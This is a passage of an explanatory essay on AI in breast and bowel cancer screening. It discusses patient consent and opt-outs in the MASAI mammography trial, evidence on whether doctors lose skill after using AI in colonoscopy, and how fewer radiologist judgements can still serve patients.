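Missing six cancers to save 610 hours of radiologists' time may be justified if they would use those hours to find more than six cancers elsewhere, but it is hard to justify if they would spend them on nothing important. Someone has to make that comparison, and knowing the AI's accuracy isn't enough to make it.

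### What the women knew

The invitation letters and text-message reminders told women about the study and linked to a website with details in Swedish and English. Women could opt out at their appointment and receive standard care. Sweden's ethics authority waived the need for written consent. Of the first 80,160 women, 127 (0.2 per cent) opted out. The others did not know whether AI had analysed their images, and neither did the staff who took them.

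Such a low figure could mean that women trusted the trial, or that few followed the link. Either way, they could ask for the old process, unlike the people subject to Robodebt.

That choice was easy to offer because the hospital was still using double reading for half of the women. If it made the AI procedure standard for everyone, it would still need enough radiologists to read the examinations of women who opted out twice without AI. This would cost little if 0.2 per cent opted out. If a scandal raised that to 20 per cent, the hospital might no longer have enough radiologists to offer the choice.

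### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

Shneiderman lists loss of skill among the difficult questions he has not resolved. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The best-known evidence of lost skill also comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

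Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after.

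All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to work without it, which would mean they had lost attention more than skill.

The drop may also have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres accept more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for every difference, and they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

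The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these patients, a lower rate than their own before they had the software, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the software didn't make up for the doctors' reduced attention, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

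| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may disappear once doctors have to work without AI again. However, some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small decline.

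Budzyń and colleagues point out that such an effect could distort trials of AI. If doctors pay less attention on days without the software, the group without AI does worse than it normally would, and the software looks better than it is. This could have happened in MASAI, where the same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose the group. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, close to the screening programme's rate of about 5 per 1,000 when the researchers planned the trial. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only 20 months and can't show what will happen to radiologists who learn the job with AI and have never had to read thousands of mammograms without it.

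### Fewer judgements, better results

A woman who goes for screening wants to know whether she has cancer. Under double reading, two radiologists judged her images without consulting her, so she lost no agency when the software sent the images to only one. The radiologists made fewer judgements, but this mattered to her only if it made the result less reliable, and the trial suggests that it did not. Automation that improves outcomes for patients can therefore be human-centred even if clinicians exercise less judgement. Insisting on a second reader just to keep humans involved would put the radiologists' role ahead of the patients' health.

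Clinicians' judgement still matters as a safeguard for patients, because software updates and new machines can change the scores, and someone has to notice if they stop making sense. A hospital could have two radiologists read a random 2 per cent of examinations without AI. With 53,000 women, this would take about 42 hours and would keep the radiologists in practice. The hospital would learn little about how many cancers the software misses, because the sample would contain only about seven cancers. To measure that, it could test both the software and the radiologists on old mammograms from women whose diagnosis it already knows.

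Women should also have a say in what counts as a better outcome. Some would want radiologists to find every in situ cancer, while others would rather risk a later diagnosis than have surgery for a growth that might never harm them. The people who run a screening programme, with or without AI, favour one of these preferences over the other when they decide which findings lead to further tests. Women could help make that decision before the programme starts. This would give them more influence than having a second radiologist look at a low-risk image.
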